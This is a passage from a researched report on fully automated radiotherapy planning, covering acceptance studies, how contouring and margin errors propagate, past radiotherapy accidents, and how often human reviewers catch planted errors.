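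The reviewers rated only ten of those 22 targets as good and two as unacceptable, so the automated plans' perfect score for target coverage is less impressive than it looks.

The study had no independent record of where the cancer was, so it isn't certain that the smaller targets were worse. For some patients the oncologists had extra images that the software didn't use. Doctors also disagree about where the prostate ends, and the reviewers rated eight of the 22 conventional targets as merely acceptable. If both median targets were spheres, their radii would differ by only about 2 mm, and Neugebauer and colleagues point out that the anatomy moves from day to day. But a contour error is the same at every session, whereas much of the daily movement averages out, and the PTV margin has to cover both.

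The three rejected automated plans were the ones in which the target overlapped an organ. None of their individual dose items was rated unacceptable, but the planning model had no good way to balance covering the target against respecting the organ's limit. The oncologists also rejected the conventional plan for one of these men because they wanted better organ sparing, so his anatomy was part of the difficulty.

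Neugebauer and colleagues argue that a workflow like this doesn't need a near-perfect success rate, because a rejected contour requires only a correction and another short run. This argument is fair, but it applies only to failures that somebody notices.

The drop in preparation time from 87 minutes to nine also needs some qualification, because the nine minutes are only the script's running time. They leave out the time staff spent outlining extra organs by hand, and apparently also the time a doctor would need to check the automated target properly. The real saving is probably still large.

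RaySearch, which makes RayStation, had paid travel costs for some of the team, and one member sits on its clinical advisory board. Blinding limits how much these ties could have affected the ratings, though raters may have recognized some of the automated plans by their smaller targets.

The comparison was partly a response to an earlier result about trust. In 2024 Gooding and colleagues published a "scan to plan" challenge for fully automated planning. According to Neugebauer and colleagues, the workflows could produce clinically acceptable plans, but people lacked trust in them, particularly because there were no conventional plans for comparison. The Heidelberg reviewers had conventional plans to compare with the automated ones, but a hospital that replaces conventional planning won't.

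### ARCHERY

ARCHERY, a much larger study, tested whether automated plans meet an international standard. It ran the Radiation Planning Assistant on the scans of more than 1,000 patients with cervical, prostate or head and neck cancer at six public hospitals in India, South Africa, Jordan and Malaysia. Each hospital treated its patients with plans it had made by its usual methods, and the automated plans went only to the reviewers.

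Aggarwal, Court and colleagues (2023), in *ARCHERY*, set out the standard before recruitment began. Two radiation oncologists, each with more than ten years of experience, score the contours independently on a four-point scale:

- 4: no edits needed
- 3: minor edits that should not have a major effect on the outcome
- 2: major edits needed, because the error could reduce the chance of cure or cause extra side effects
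- 1: as serious as a 2, but the treating physician could not reasonably have avoided it

If one reviewer passes the contours and the other fails them, a third decides. Software checks the dose against limits taken from recent trials and scores it on a similar scale. When a plan misses a limit, two reviewers judge whether something about the patient, such as a very extensive tumour, justifies the miss. A plan succeeds only if both its contours and its dose score 3 or 4. Court, whose team built the Assistant, is one of the investigators, but a British quality-assurance group for radiotherapy trials coordinates the scoring.

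The investigators expected 95% of plans to pass, based on the literature on radiotherapy plans in general. They aimed for about 330 patients with each cancer, to have a good chance that the lower confidence limit would be above 90%. They thought clinicians would be unlikely to accept a pass rate of, say, 80%.

Aggarwal presented the cervical and prostate results in Stockholm on 18 May 2026, in a session listed in ESTRO's *Highlights* (2026). University College London reported pass rates of more than 95% for cervical cancer and 85% for prostate cancer in an announcement republished by ecancer, an oncology education charity. The university described the prostate pass rate as suitable for routine use.

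That is hard to reconcile with the protocol. If about 330 prostate patients contributed, an 85% pass rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 81% to 89%, entirely below the 90% threshold. The cervical result appears to meet the investigators' own threshold, but the prostate result doesn't. Software that gets 85% of prostate plans right may still be very useful where oncologists are scarce, as long as someone finds and corrects the other 15%.

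The announcements don't explain why plans failed, so it is unclear whether contours or dose caused most of the failures. King's College London's *AI tool for radiotherapy shows promise in global effort* (2026) describes the results as "pre-publication". The head and neck results were due later in 2026 and don't appear to be out as of early December. They will test fewer automated steps, because a clinician draws the visible tumour by hand before the software starts.

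The panel scores only the automated plans. Aggarwal and colleagues chose an external standard because they wanted results that would apply to hospitals everywhere, which is reasonable. But without a comparison, we can't tell whether the hospitals' own prostate plans would have scored 75%, 85% or 98%. The protocol describes the review as double-blind, but blinding can't do much to hide a plan's source if the same software made every plan.

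### The nasopharynx study

A cancer center in Guangzhou has used automated plans to treat patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma. This cancer grows behind the nose, close to the brainstem and the optic nerves, and is among the harder ones to plan. *Real-Time AI-Based Radiotherapy Planning for Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that enrolled 242 consecutive patients at Sun Yat-sen University Cancer Center between March 2022 and November 2024. Each patient had a scan, a plan and a first treatment in one session on an all-in-one machine from United Imaging, which employs some of the researchers.

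Staff accepted 225 of 237 plans (94.9%) after a single automated optimisation. Of the other 12, seven had too much dose in the target, three exceeded an organ dose limit and two needed small contour edits. Five more sessions broke down, two because contouring took too long, two because the planning system crashed and one because the network failed. Counting these as failures lowers the rate to 93.0%.

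The 95% figure covers less of the workflow than Heidelberg's 86%, because physicians in Guangzhou reviewed the contours before planning began. An earlier test of the Radiation Planning Assistant also used the patients' original, approved contours. In that study, *Clinical acceptability of automated radiation treatment planning*, 14 oncologists from different institutions compared automated and clinical plans for 50 head and neck patients, without knowing which was which, and found both kinds acceptable. Together with the rejections at Heidelberg, these results suggest that automated planning works well when the contours are right, and that automated contouring is the weaker step. The cancers and reviewers also differed between the studies, so this is only a rough inference.

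Plans in Guangzhou could be accepted without meeting every listed goal. The parotid glands, which make saliva, received 31.4 Gy on average against a limit of 30 Gy, and the submandibular glands received 51.5 Gy against a limit of 35 Gy. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the glands being close to the tumour. The optimiser also gave the glands a lower priority than the brainstem and spinal cord. An experienced planner might well have made the same compromise. Accepting a plan was therefore a judgement about trade-offs, made by people who knew that software had produced the plan and who had a patient waiting for it.

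It is also unclear whether the planning model would do as well at other hospitals. Wang's team trained it on 890 earlier cases from a single institution, then tested it on 245 past cases from five hospitals, using the same contours as the manual plans. The automated plans were mostly as good as the manual ones or better. At one of the outside hospitals, they covered the target better but gave significantly more dose to the salivary glands, the inner ear and the thyroid. The planners there had consistently put organ sparing first, so their oncologists might have rejected plans that oncologists in Guangzhou would approve.

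### What "clinically acceptable" means

The phrase "clinically acceptable" has no agreed definition. In *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, Baroudi, Brock and colleagues (2023) describe rating scales with three, four and five points, which put the line between pass and fail in different places. They also warn that ratings are subjective and that reviewers in such studies often lack information they would have in the clinic, such as physical examination findings.

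An earlier study of the Assistant's cervical plans gives an idea of how much a plan's score depends on the reviewer. In *Clinical acceptability of fully automated external beam radiotherapy for cervical cancer*, Rhee, Jhingran and colleagues (2022) made plans for 35 scans with each of three techniques, and two oncologists scored every plan from 1 to 5. For arc treatments, 94% of the scores were 4 or 5, meaning the plan was acceptable without changes.

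Before the scoring, however, Rhee's team showed each oncologist a small sample of plans and adjusted all the plans if that oncologist kept raising the same objection. One reviewer of the arc plans accepted 95% of the prescribed dose to the PTV, so the team scaled the plans down, and that reviewer gave all 35 the top score. The other reviewed the unscaled plans and passed 31, marking down four because part of the PTV got too little dose. It is useful to know that the software can adapt to differences in how clinics prescribe, but the 94% partly measures how well the team had matched the plans to two people's preferences.

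The studies also differ in whom they left out:

| Study | Who judged | What counted as success | Who was left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neugebauer and colleagues | Oncologists unaware of each plan's source | "Good" or "acceptable" overall | Men with artificial hips or certain earlier prostate procedures |
| ARCHERY | Two outside experts, with a third to settle disagreements | 3 or 4 out of 4 for both contours and dose | Patients with metal implants in the treated area, after surgery to remove the tumour, or treated only for symptoms |
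| Wang and colleagues | The treating team | No second optimisation | Patients with distant spread or earlier head and neck radiotherapy, and the five interrupted sessions |
| Rhee and colleagues | Two oncologists per plan | 4 or 5 out of 5 | Women without a uterus, or with disease in the vagina or the lymph nodes beside the aorta |

These exclusions are sensible, since nobody should test new software first on the anatomy most likely to cause errors, but they limit the results to patients like those studied. For example, all 242 people in the Guangzhou study were in good general health. ISRCTN's *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence tool to automate radiotherapy treatment* (2022), the registry entry for ARCHERY, lists the metal-implant exclusion only from July 2025, about a year and a half after the first patient could enrol. The hospitals may already have been excluding these patients.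 The acceptance rates also hold only if whoever screens patients for the software makes no mistakes.

A more basic problem is that acceptance depends on the reviewer's judgment, so a plan counts as a success if the reviewer misses its errors. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10 of 100 plans contain a serious error and that reviewers reject no sound plans. A careful reviewer who finds six of the ten accepts 94% of the plans, including four bad ones. A careless reviewer who finds only two accepts 98%, including eight bad ones. For the same set of plans, missing more errors raises the acceptance rate, so the rate can't be interpreted without knowing how many errors reviewers miss. None of these studies measured that.

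Reviewers can also wrongly mark down software that draws a structure well, if doctors habitually draw it badly. Baroudi and colleagues cite work in which heart doses calculated from automated contours correlated more strongly with patients' survival than doses calculated from manual ones. Some of the Heidelberg reviewers' objections may have been mistakes of this kind, but there is no way yet to tell how many.

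Blinding stops reviewers from favouring or penalising a plan because software made it, which makes the Heidelberg ratings the fairest comparison of plan quality among these studies. But in ordinary use, reviewers will know that software made the plan, and they may look less closely after a hundred good ones in a row. A blinded study of 22 patients is therefore weak evidence of how carefully a busy oncologist will check automated plans in routine use.

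### How much a clean record can show

Suppose, generously, that someone had rechecked every patient in these studies with better information and found no serious error that the reviewers had missed. A simple calculation shows how much reassurance that would give.

If the true rate of such errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%; any higher rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms:

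n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If none of the 22 Heidelberg patients had an error, that would rule out only error rates above about 14% (3/22). An error-free record in the 237 Guangzhou patients would rule out rates above about 1.3%. To show that fewer than 1 patient in 1,000 is affected, a hospital needs about 3,000 patients without an error. If one error occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the hospital needs about 4,700 patients to support the same claim.

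The Guangzhou team's development work illustrates that a small test with no failures proves little. The team tried four versions of the planning model on the same 20 patients, and a senior oncologist accepted every plan from the last two. By the rule of three, 20 acceptances out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 15%. When the final version went into use, about 5% of its plans needed a second run.

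The rule also assumes that patients are independent and that future patients resemble past ones. Software can violate both assumptions. A wrong setting in a stored protocol affects every patient assigned to it, and a new version of a contouring network may fail in cases that the old one handled. Three thousand clean cases with one version at one hospital are therefore weaker evidence about the next version, or about a hospital that scans its patients differently.

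Following patients after treatment would avoid relying on reviewers' opinions, but few studies do it. Aggarwal and colleagues decided against collecting outcomes in ARCHERY because nobody was treated with the automated plans, and because they expected no important differences in tumour control or side effects if a plan met the standard. Veeva's *A randomized evaluation of machine learning assisted radiation treatment planning* lists a trial that assigns 204 head and neck patients to machine-learning-assisted or standard planning. *Beyond Standard Radiotherapy* mentions only a few trials, including what appears to be this one, whose measures include short-term side effects and patients' own reports. The trial may show whether the average patient does better or worse with an automated plan, but it is too small to rule out rare errors. Even if all 204 patients received automated plans and none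 came to harm from one, the rule of three would still allow a rate of harm of up to about 1.5%.

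## How does an error in one step travel through the steps after it?

How far an error travels depends on whether a later step has information that conflicts with it, and most steps have none. A planning program that receives a wrong prescription or contour has nothing to check it against, so it works correctly from the wrong input and produces a plan that looks normal. Other errors cause a problem in a later step, for example when the next model can't handle the anatomy or a second calculation gives a different result. People are much more likely to notice these errors.

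### Wrong instructions, carried out correctly

A wrong prescription is the simplest case. When a user enters 66 Gy instead of 60 Gy, as Court and colleagues did on purpose, the optimiser aims for 66 Gy. If the number of sessions stays at 20, the target receives 3.3 Gy a session instead of 3 Gy, and so does any rectal wall inside the PTV. A summary of target coverage shows nothing unusual, because it compares the dose with the prescription as entered. The organ limits offer a faint clue, because they are fixed in gray and it is harder to keep 97% of the rectum below 60 Gy when the target next to it is prescribed 66 Gy.

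The reverse mistake is harder to spot. Kisling and colleagues considered a physician who means to change the default prescription and forgets. The plan then has the usual dose for that kind of patient, so a reviewer who compares it with the expected value finds a match. Three physicists scored this failure at 4 for occurrence, 9 for severity and 7 for detectability, which gives a risk number of 252. The team's extra checks for the Radiation Planning Assistant lowered the average risk number across all 113 causes of failure from 91 to 68, but none of them addressed the forgotten change, so its score stayed at 252. All of these numbers come from expert scoring rather than measured detection rates.

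### A plan scored against the wrong outline

A wrong margin can make a plan look better than the correct one. Suppose a prostate is a sphere with a radius of 25 mm, which has a volume of about 65 cubic centimetres. The volume of a sphere is 4/3 × π × r³, so the PTV comes to:

- about 125 cubic centimetres with a 6 mm margin (r = 31 mm);
- about 92 cubic centimetres with a 3 mm margin (r = 28 mm).

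If somebody enters a PTV margin of 3 mm instead of the 6 mm in the directive, the optimiser has to give at least 57 Gy to 98% of a PTV of only 92 cubic centimetres. This is easier because the smaller PTV extends less far into the rectum and bladder. The plan passes on target coverage, and the organ doses probably improve. The missing shell of 33 cubic centimetres, about a quarter of the correct PTV, doesn't exist as a structure in the file, so it has no dose goal and no curve on the histogram.

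Court and colleagues made four plans with a 3 mm margin and measured the dose to both the PTV that the software had used and the PTV that the directive called for. The table gives the median D98%.

| Target | Required | On the PTV used for planning | On the correct PTV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 57.0 Gy | 59.0 Gy | 56.2 Gy |
| Seminal vesicles | 44.65 Gy | 46.2 Gy | 43.6 Gy |
| Pelvic lymph nodes | 44.65 Gy | 44.9 Gy | 41.8 Gy |

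All three targets passed when checked against the wrong outline but failed when checked against the right one. Only two of the four plans treated the lymph nodes, so the shortfalls are rough estimates. The prostate figure is less alarming than the lost volume suggests, because the dose falls off gradually beyond the PTV. The directive's margin towards the rectum was also only 4 mm, so the error there was 1 mm.

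With a margin error, the prostate is still covered as long as it lies where it did on the planning scan, but the patient loses the allowance for movement. A CTV drawn too small can be worse, because the omitted tissue may not get the full dose from the first session onward. At Heidelberg, the automated targets were smaller but were still rated well for coverage. Neugebauer and colleagues nevertheless want a systematic review of every automated target before approval, because undersized targets may lead to too little dose.

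### Why 2 mm in a contour matters more than 2 mm on the couch

A patient who lies 2 mm too far to the left on Monday may lie 1 mm too far to the right on Tuesday. If these daily errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 2 mm, their average over 20 sessions has a standard deviation of 2/√20, or about 0.4 mm. The shifts still blur the dose at the edge of the target, but they don't underdose the same tissue every day. A contour that stops 2 mm short repeats that error at all 20 sessions, because every session uses the same plan. Physicists call the daily errors random and the repeated ones systematic. Averaging helps less in short courses. Over five sessions, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.9 mm.

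The usual formula for choosing a margin treats the two kinds of error very differently. Marcel van Herk and colleagues published it in 2000:

M = 2.5 Σ + 0.7 σ

M is the margin between CTV and PTV. Σ is the standard deviation of the systematic errors across patients, and σ is the standard deviation of the random errors from day to day. The goal is for 90% of patients to receive at least 95% of the prescribed dose throughout the CTV. The factor is 2.5 because, if systematic errors follow a normal distribution in each of three directions, 90% of patients have a total displacement of less than 2.5 standard deviations. The random term is smaller because it only has to make up for the blurring.

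A clinic with Σ = 1.8 mm and σ = 2 mm should have a margin of 2.5 × 1.8 + 0.7 × 2 = 5.9 mm, close to the 6 mm in the directive. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If a new random error with a standard deviation of 2 mm is added, σ rises to 2.8 mm and the margin grows by 0.6 mm, to 6.5 mm. If an error of the same size comes from contouring instead, it is systematic, so Σ rises to 2.7 mm and the margin grows by 2.2 mm, to 8.1 mm.

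The formula can also be used to estimate the effect of the mistyped margin. Random errors account for 1.4 mm of the 3 mm, which leaves 1.6 mm for systematic errors, less than one standard deviation. Only about 15% of patients have a systematic error that small in three dimensions, so the share who meet the dose standard falls from 90% to about 15%. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that the dose has dropped to 95% at the edge of the PTV, whereas in Court and colleagues' plans a good deal of dose reached the tissue beyond. Many of the patients who miss the standard would probably miss it only slightly.

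Margins are a poor remedy for software that draws every target too small, because the margin formula is meant for errors that scatter around zero, with as many outlines too large as too small. The clinic has to know about a consistent error in one direction before it can correct it in the contouring itself.

### What unedited contours do to the dose

The effect of a contouring error depends on how much dose lies near it. If the contour is 3 mm off on the side of the bladder away from the target, where there is very little radiation, the bladder's dose figures barely change. A 3 mm error next to the target can change whether the plan meets a dose limit.

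*Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (2025) compared automated plans based on pelvic organ contours that doctors had corrected with plans based on uncorrected ones, and found no difference in target coverage or organ dose. Early-career doctors took about ten minutes to make the corrections, which seem to have had little benefit for these patients. The comparison varied only the organ contours, so it doesn't support leaving the target unedited.

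*Cross‐anatomical evaluation of a deep‐learning auto‐contouring system* (2026) covered 29 organs in several parts of the body. For 88.1% of the structures, the dose or volume figures on automatic contours lay within 5% of those on manual contours. The disagreements over dose limits are more informative than the average. Of all the violations that appeared on at least one set of contours:

- 73.7% appeared on both;
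- 24.6% appeared only on the automatic contours, so they would be false alarms if the manual contours were right;
- 1.7% appeared only on the manual contours, so a reviewer relying on the automatic ones would have missed them.

The 1.7% looks very small, but it depends on which contours the planner used. An optimiser pushes dose away from the outlines it receives. If it worked from the manual contours, the dose is already shaped to fit them, and most unexpected doses appear on the automatic ones. In a fully automated workflow the optimiser works from the automatic contours, so most unexpected doses could appear on the manual ones instead. It is sounder to make a new plan on the questionable contours and then measure its dose on the trusted ones.

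In *A dual-layer quality assurance approach leveraging dose prediction for efficient review*, Poel, Kamath and colleagues (2025) studied 30 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They altered the outlines of 17 nearby organs by hand to imitate realistic mistakes, then optimised one plan for each patient on the correct outlines and another on the altered ones. They scored each altered outline on its shape, on the change in dose and on how close the dose came to the organ's limit. Of 507 outlines, 180 (36%) scored badly enough to need a clinician's attention. This suggests that many visible contour errors around the brain have little effect on treatment, though a large minority deserve a closer look. The figure doesn't measure how often contouring software makes serious mistakes, because the researchers created the errors themselves.

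There is less evidence on targets, and it is less reassuring. *Clinical feasibility of Ethos auto-segmentation for adaptive whole-breast cancer treatment* (2024) tested Varian's Ethos, a system for online adaptive radiotherapy, in which staff redraw the contours and replan from that day's scan while the patient lies on the couch. The researchers had Ethos plan on unedited contours and measured the dose on physicians' contours. Two oncologists also graded the contours and judged that 98.6% of those the network drew for important nearby structures needed minor changes at most, compared with 86.7% of the CTVs, which the software had carried over from an earlier scan. The worst results were for the boost, a smaller region that receives extra dose, where the oncologists considered 22.2% of the contours unusable or in need of major correction. Planning on these without edits would have aimed the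 highest dose at a seriously wrong outline in about one case in five.

All these comparisons treat a manual contour as correct, but experts disagree with each other. In *Evaluating the dosimetric impact of deep‐learning‐based auto‐segmentation in prostate cancer radiotherapy* (2024), automatic outlines of the bladder and both femoral heads differed less from either of two manual sets than the manual sets differed from each other. For those organs, a small difference in dose between automatic and manual contours may reflect only the ordinary variation between doctors. The same reasoning doesn't apply to large errors or to target contours.

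### Inputs the next model cannot handle

Some upstream errors produce a plan that people can see is bad. In the three rejected Heidelberg plans, for example, the target overlapped an organ. A dose-prediction network with few such overlaps in its training data may predict a compromise dose that suits neither structure, and the mimicking step then builds a plan to match it.

Poel and colleagues had a related problem. Their dose-prediction network couldn't account for overlapping structures, so its predictions for the lens and retina were inaccurate. Better contours would not have fixed this, because the limitation was in the network's design.

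An overlap can be real or come from a contouring mistake. At Heidelberg the software sometimes drew the boundary between bladder and prostate slightly wrong. The planning model receives the same kind of input either way, so it can't distinguish a real overlap from a mistaken one. A small contour error may therefore have a large effect on the plan if it creates a conflict that the model handles badly. Such a failure tends to be visible in the dose, unlike the mistyped margin.

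### The same mistake in every patient

A planner who misreads a number usually harms one patient, but a wrong setting in shared equipment or software affects every patient treated with it until somebody notices. Public Health England's *Radiotherapy error and near miss reporting* (2021) describes two British examples. In 1988 staff miscalibrated a cobalt treatment machine after changing its radioactive source, and nobody checked the calibration independently. Over the next five months, 207 patients received a dose 25% too high. In the other case, a new planning system already included a correction factor, but staff kept applying it themselves as well. As a result, 1,045 patients received doses 5% to 30% too low between 1982 and 1991.

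In the second case, no patient's plan stood out because every plan contained the same mistake. Such an error can occur in many parts of an automated workflow, including stored protocols, density tables, default margins and the contouring network. However, because the error is consistent, a hospital that finds it can identify every affected patient and correct their plans in the same way, which is rarely possible with scattered human slips.

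### Glasgow, 2006

The overdose of Lisa Norris, a 15-year-old with a brain tumour, also began with a number that staff scaled twice. Between 5 and 31 January 2006, she received 58% more radiation than intended at the Beatson Oncology Centre in Glasgow, according to the Scottish Executive's *Unintended overexposure of patient Lisa Norris during radiotherapy treatment* (2006). Public Health England attributes the miscalculation partly to a change in how staff used the planning system after an upgrade to the software that manages patients' treatment.

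A linear accelerator's output is measured in monitor units, and a plan has to state how many each beam should deliver. Before the upgrade, staff transferred this number by hand in a normalised form (the units needed for a standard dose), and somebody then multiplied it by the patient's daily dose. The upgraded programs could transfer the number electronically. The blog post *Lisa Norris' Death by Software Changes* explains that they sent the actual number of units, already adjusted for the patient's dose. The paper form for Norris's type of treatment still called for the normalised number, so staff adjusted it for the dose a second time. Another blog, Science 2.0, gives 159 monitor units instead of 94.5, an excess of 68%. Its count of treatment sessions is inconsistent, so the official 58% is the safer figure for the whole overdose.

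The official report traced the accident mainly to "a single erroneous entry" on the planning form, as quoted in Reuters' *Paperwork error led to teen's radiation overdose*. Senior staff checked the work and missed the error. *Unintended Exposure of Patient Lisa Norris During Radiotherapy Treatment* (2010), a summary on the American patient-safety site PSNet, lists inexperience and gaps in supervision among the causes. The department discovered the mistake only because the same planner made it again, according to an archived BBC article on News Sniffer.

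Lisa Norris died that October, aged 16. Her father believed the radiation killed her. In the covering note to the Scottish Government's *Unintended overexposure of a patient during radiotherapy treatment* (2016), the inspector who investigated the case later wrote that she died of the tumour.

Multiplying by the daily dose had been correct for years, and the electronic transfer was a sensible improvement, but the combination was dangerous because one form still assumed the old kind of number. Full automation changes many of these transfers at once, and a hospital's forms, spreadsheets and habits may not change as quickly. In IPEM's *Towards Safer Radiotherapy*, British professional bodies later asked departments to assess the risks, update their documents and train everyone involved before introducing a new technique. For an automated workflow, that requires checking what each number means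 on both sides of every transfer, even when the transfer itself works perfectly.

### Errors that come to a halt

The safest outcome is for the process to stop. This happened in Guangzhou when the contouring network failed and the planning system crashed, which only delayed those patients. Developers can also build in a comparison that stops the process when two results disagree. Kisling and colleagues worried that the early Radiation Planning Assistant might mistake a wire or another bright object for one of the skin markers it used to find the isocentre, so a second program searched for bright objects arranged in a triangle. If the two results disagreed, the system flagged the plan for a person to check. With this comparison and a guided manual check, the risk number for the failure fell from 504 to 315. It was still the highest on the list, because stray objects can also make the second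 search less reliable.

An error can continue even after a check correctly detects it. At the Edinburgh Cancer Centre in September 2015, staff made an error when calculating a neck treatment by hand. A checking program called RadCalc correctly showed that the result was 100% too high, but the radiographers thought the program was wrong and asked a physicist for help. According to the Scottish Government report, the physicist then obtained a RadCalc result that seemed to agree with the manual one, for reasons that remain unclear. The patient received 40 Gy in five sessions, twice the intended dose.

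### Errors that automation prevents

The Edinburgh error started with a manual calculation, which an automated workflow doesn't have. Handovers between people cause similar errors. In a case from the reporting system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2016), a patient was supposed to receive 24 Gy to the whole brain in sessions of 2 Gy. The planning therapists assumed the more common schedule of 4 Gy a session and asked colleagues to get confirmation, which never came. They calculated the beams for 4 Gy, while somebody entered 2 Gy in the system that records treatment. A workflow that used the dose from one approved form at every step would have prevented the mismatch, but it couldn't have corrected a wrong entry on the form.

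Partial automation brings only part of the benefit. In 2007 England's chief medical officer warned that hospitals were making errors when they moved data from planning computers to treatment machines (Digital Health, *CMO flags up issues with computerised radiotherapy*, 2007). Each program worked, but the transfer between them was unsafe. Kisling and colleagues expect automation to prevent many transcription errors of this kind, which seems right for any step where software replaces retyping.

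It is harder to say how much safer this makes radiotherapy overall. The UK Health Security Agency's *Biennial radiotherapy error data analysis and learning report* (2024) covers 22,113 voluntary reports from 2022 and 2023, of which 97.5% described events with little or no effect on the patient. Data entry and documenting instructions were among the most common categories, though documentation made up only 3.6% of reports in 2023. Planning before treatment accounted for 14.4% of all reports. Imaging at the treatment machine accounted for 22.6%, and automated planning would prevent few of those. Staff chose what to report, and a minor imaging fault is easier to notice than a wrong margin, so planning errors may make up a larger share of all errors than of reported ones.

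### Few public reports so far

Public reports of incidents with auto-contouring or auto-planning are scarce. The UK agency says it has begun to receive reports from online adaptive radiotherapy, which depends heavily on both, but they are very few and sometimes hard to identify. They are hard to identify partly because the coding scheme, last updated in 2017, classifies an error mainly by the step where it happened. The category "target and organ at risk delineation", for example, doesn't distinguish a neural network's outline from a doctor's. The agency plans to revise the scheme and has asked hospitals to report every error and near miss with adaptive systems.

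*Strengthening incident learning in radiotherapy practice*, which draws on a 24-month European study called MARLIN, found that incident reporting systems still vary widely between countries, even though EU rules require them. *Adaptive radiotherapy incident-informed team training* (2026) contains one of the few collections of incidents that directly concern automation. Staff at two institutions reviewed 41 incidents with Ethos from 2024 and sorted them by whether the patient, the user or the system was the main cause. Some incidents came from a formal reporting system and others from team members' memories, so the collection can't be used to calculate an error rate per patient.

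The small number of reports is weak evidence of safety, because staff can only report errors they have found. When a plan meets every goal on the wrong contour, they have little reason to look for an error.

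## How many errors do human reviewers catch?

In tests with planted errors, medical physicists find about two thirds of the errors in ordinary plans. In one hospital's records of real near misses, they caught fewer than half. With automated plans, reviewers catch some kinds of error nearly every time and others hardly ever, depending mostly on whether the error shows up somewhere they normally look.

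### Ordinary plans

Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, examined three years of near misses that staff at their hospital had reported. They found 356 potentially serious ones that began before the physics plan review, and judged that the review had caught or could have caught 180 of them (51%). Of these, 125 went through a review, and the physicist caught 47 (38%). An earlier, smaller study, *Quantifying the Effectiveness of the Physics Pre-Treatment Plan Review for Detecting Errors* (2015), found a similar rate, 31 out of 73 (42%).

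The same group then ran a seeded-error study. Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans to quantify the effectiveness*, planted 17 errors in six mock charts, choosing the ones that scored highest for frequency and severity in two incident-reporting systems. Eight physicists reviewed the charts, which gave 113 chances to find an error, and they found it 67% of the time. The rate depended heavily on the error:

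| Planted error | Reviews that found it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong isocentre in the reference image | 93% | 70–99% |
| Planned dose differs from the prescription | 92% | 67–99% |
| Invalid quality-assurance result | 85% | 58–96% |
| Isocentre in the wrong place in the planning system | 38% | 18–64% |
| Wrong CT dataset | 0% | 0–39% |

The reference image is an X-ray-like picture, calculated from the CT, that therapists use to line up the patient. The 0% for the wrong CT probably comes from only six reviews, since that number would give an upper limit of 39%. Still, the pattern makes sense. A physicist who compares the planned dose with the prescription has two numbers that should match, but a CT from the wrong date looks normal unless the physicist checks which scan it is.

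Reviewers can also notice a problem without finding its cause. *Simulated Errors in Mock Radiotherapy Plans to Quantify the Effectiveness* (Gopan, Kalet and colleagues, 2016), an early report on the mock charts, found that every reviewer noticed when a plan had failed its pre-treatment measurement, but fewer than 20% identified the error that had caused the failure.

The two studies give such different rates for several reasons. Incident records leave out errors that nobody finds, which makes the review look better than it is. But a physicist who spots an error may phone the planner to have it fixed without either of them filing a report, which makes the review look worse. Suppose a physicist catches 67 of 100 errors. If staff report only 20 of those catches but all 33 of the missed errors when they surface later, the records show 20 catches out of 53, or 38%. Under-reporting alone could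 therefore explain the gap, though nobody has measured whether it does.

The mock charts have the opposite weakness, because each contained several errors and physicists who know that a chart is a mock-up have good reason to look for them. The mix of errors also differed between the studies. For ordinary plans, a hospital can't estimate the overall detection rate much more precisely than 40% to 70%, and the rate varies by more than that between types of error.

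Reviewers aren't much more likely to catch a serious error than a minor one. Johnson, Schubert and colleagues (2022), in *Experience and Survey Results From a National Hands-On Workshop*, gave participants 20 minutes to review each of two mock cases. The planted errors included an undocumented pacemaker and a wrongly drawn target. Detection rates ranged from 21% to 92% and correlated only weakly (r = 0.4) with the priority an expert risk assessment had given each type of error.

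### Doctors reviewing each other's plans

Physician peer review performs about as well. In *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020) slipped plans with simulated errors into a department's real weekly meetings. The doctors caught 55% of the plans with clinically significant problems.

Three other radiation oncologists, Chera, Potters and Marks (2020), report in their editorial on the study, *Restructuring Our Approach to Peer Review*, that the meetings averaged 75 seconds per case. Doctors caught 75% of the planted plans in the first 30 minutes of a meeting but only 25% in the last 30. Detection also rose from 33% in the first five weeks to 73% in the last four, as more of the senior doctors learned about the study. If that knowledge caused the rise, the 33% figure is closer to everyday performance. Most of the errors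 were in plans for palliative treatment, which doctors may have thought needed less scrutiny.

Chera and colleagues want peer review to take place after contouring, and planning to wait until the doctors have settled any problems. At Northwell Health in New York, where Potters works, doctors changed 28% of nearly 12,000 cases at peer review meetings held at this stage. Many of these changes were probably matters of preference, but about a third altered the outline of a target or an organ. Chera and colleagues also think doctors are less willing to ask for changes once a plan exists. A fully automated workflow produces the plan before any doctor has seen the contours, so it removes the stage at which Chera and colleagues think review works best. But replanning takes only minutes in such a workflow, which should make doctors less reluctant to ask for changes.

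### Planted errors in automated plans

The first tests with automated plans gave results similar to those for ordinary plans. Nealon and colleagues gave eight experienced physicists ten plans each from the Radiation Planning Assistant, five of which contained an error. After a two-week break, the physicists reviewed ten more with a 90-item checklist. The errors were treatment of the wrong side, an unidentified isocentre, wrong target coverage, a misplaced reference point and bad normalisation, in which the software scaled the whole plan to too high or too low a dose.

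Most of the physicists found the checklist too long, so the team cut it to 18 items focused on errors in the Assistant's output. They then tested it on 14 physics residents, who are physicists still in clinical training. Six had the checklist and eight did not.

| Reviewers | All errors found | Wrong target coverage found |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists, no checklist | 27 of 40 (68%) | 50% |
| Physicists, 90-item checklist | 35 of 40 (88%) | 100% |
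| Residents, no checklist | 21 of 40 (53%) | 0% |
| Residents, 18-item checklist | 21 of 30 (70%) | 17% |

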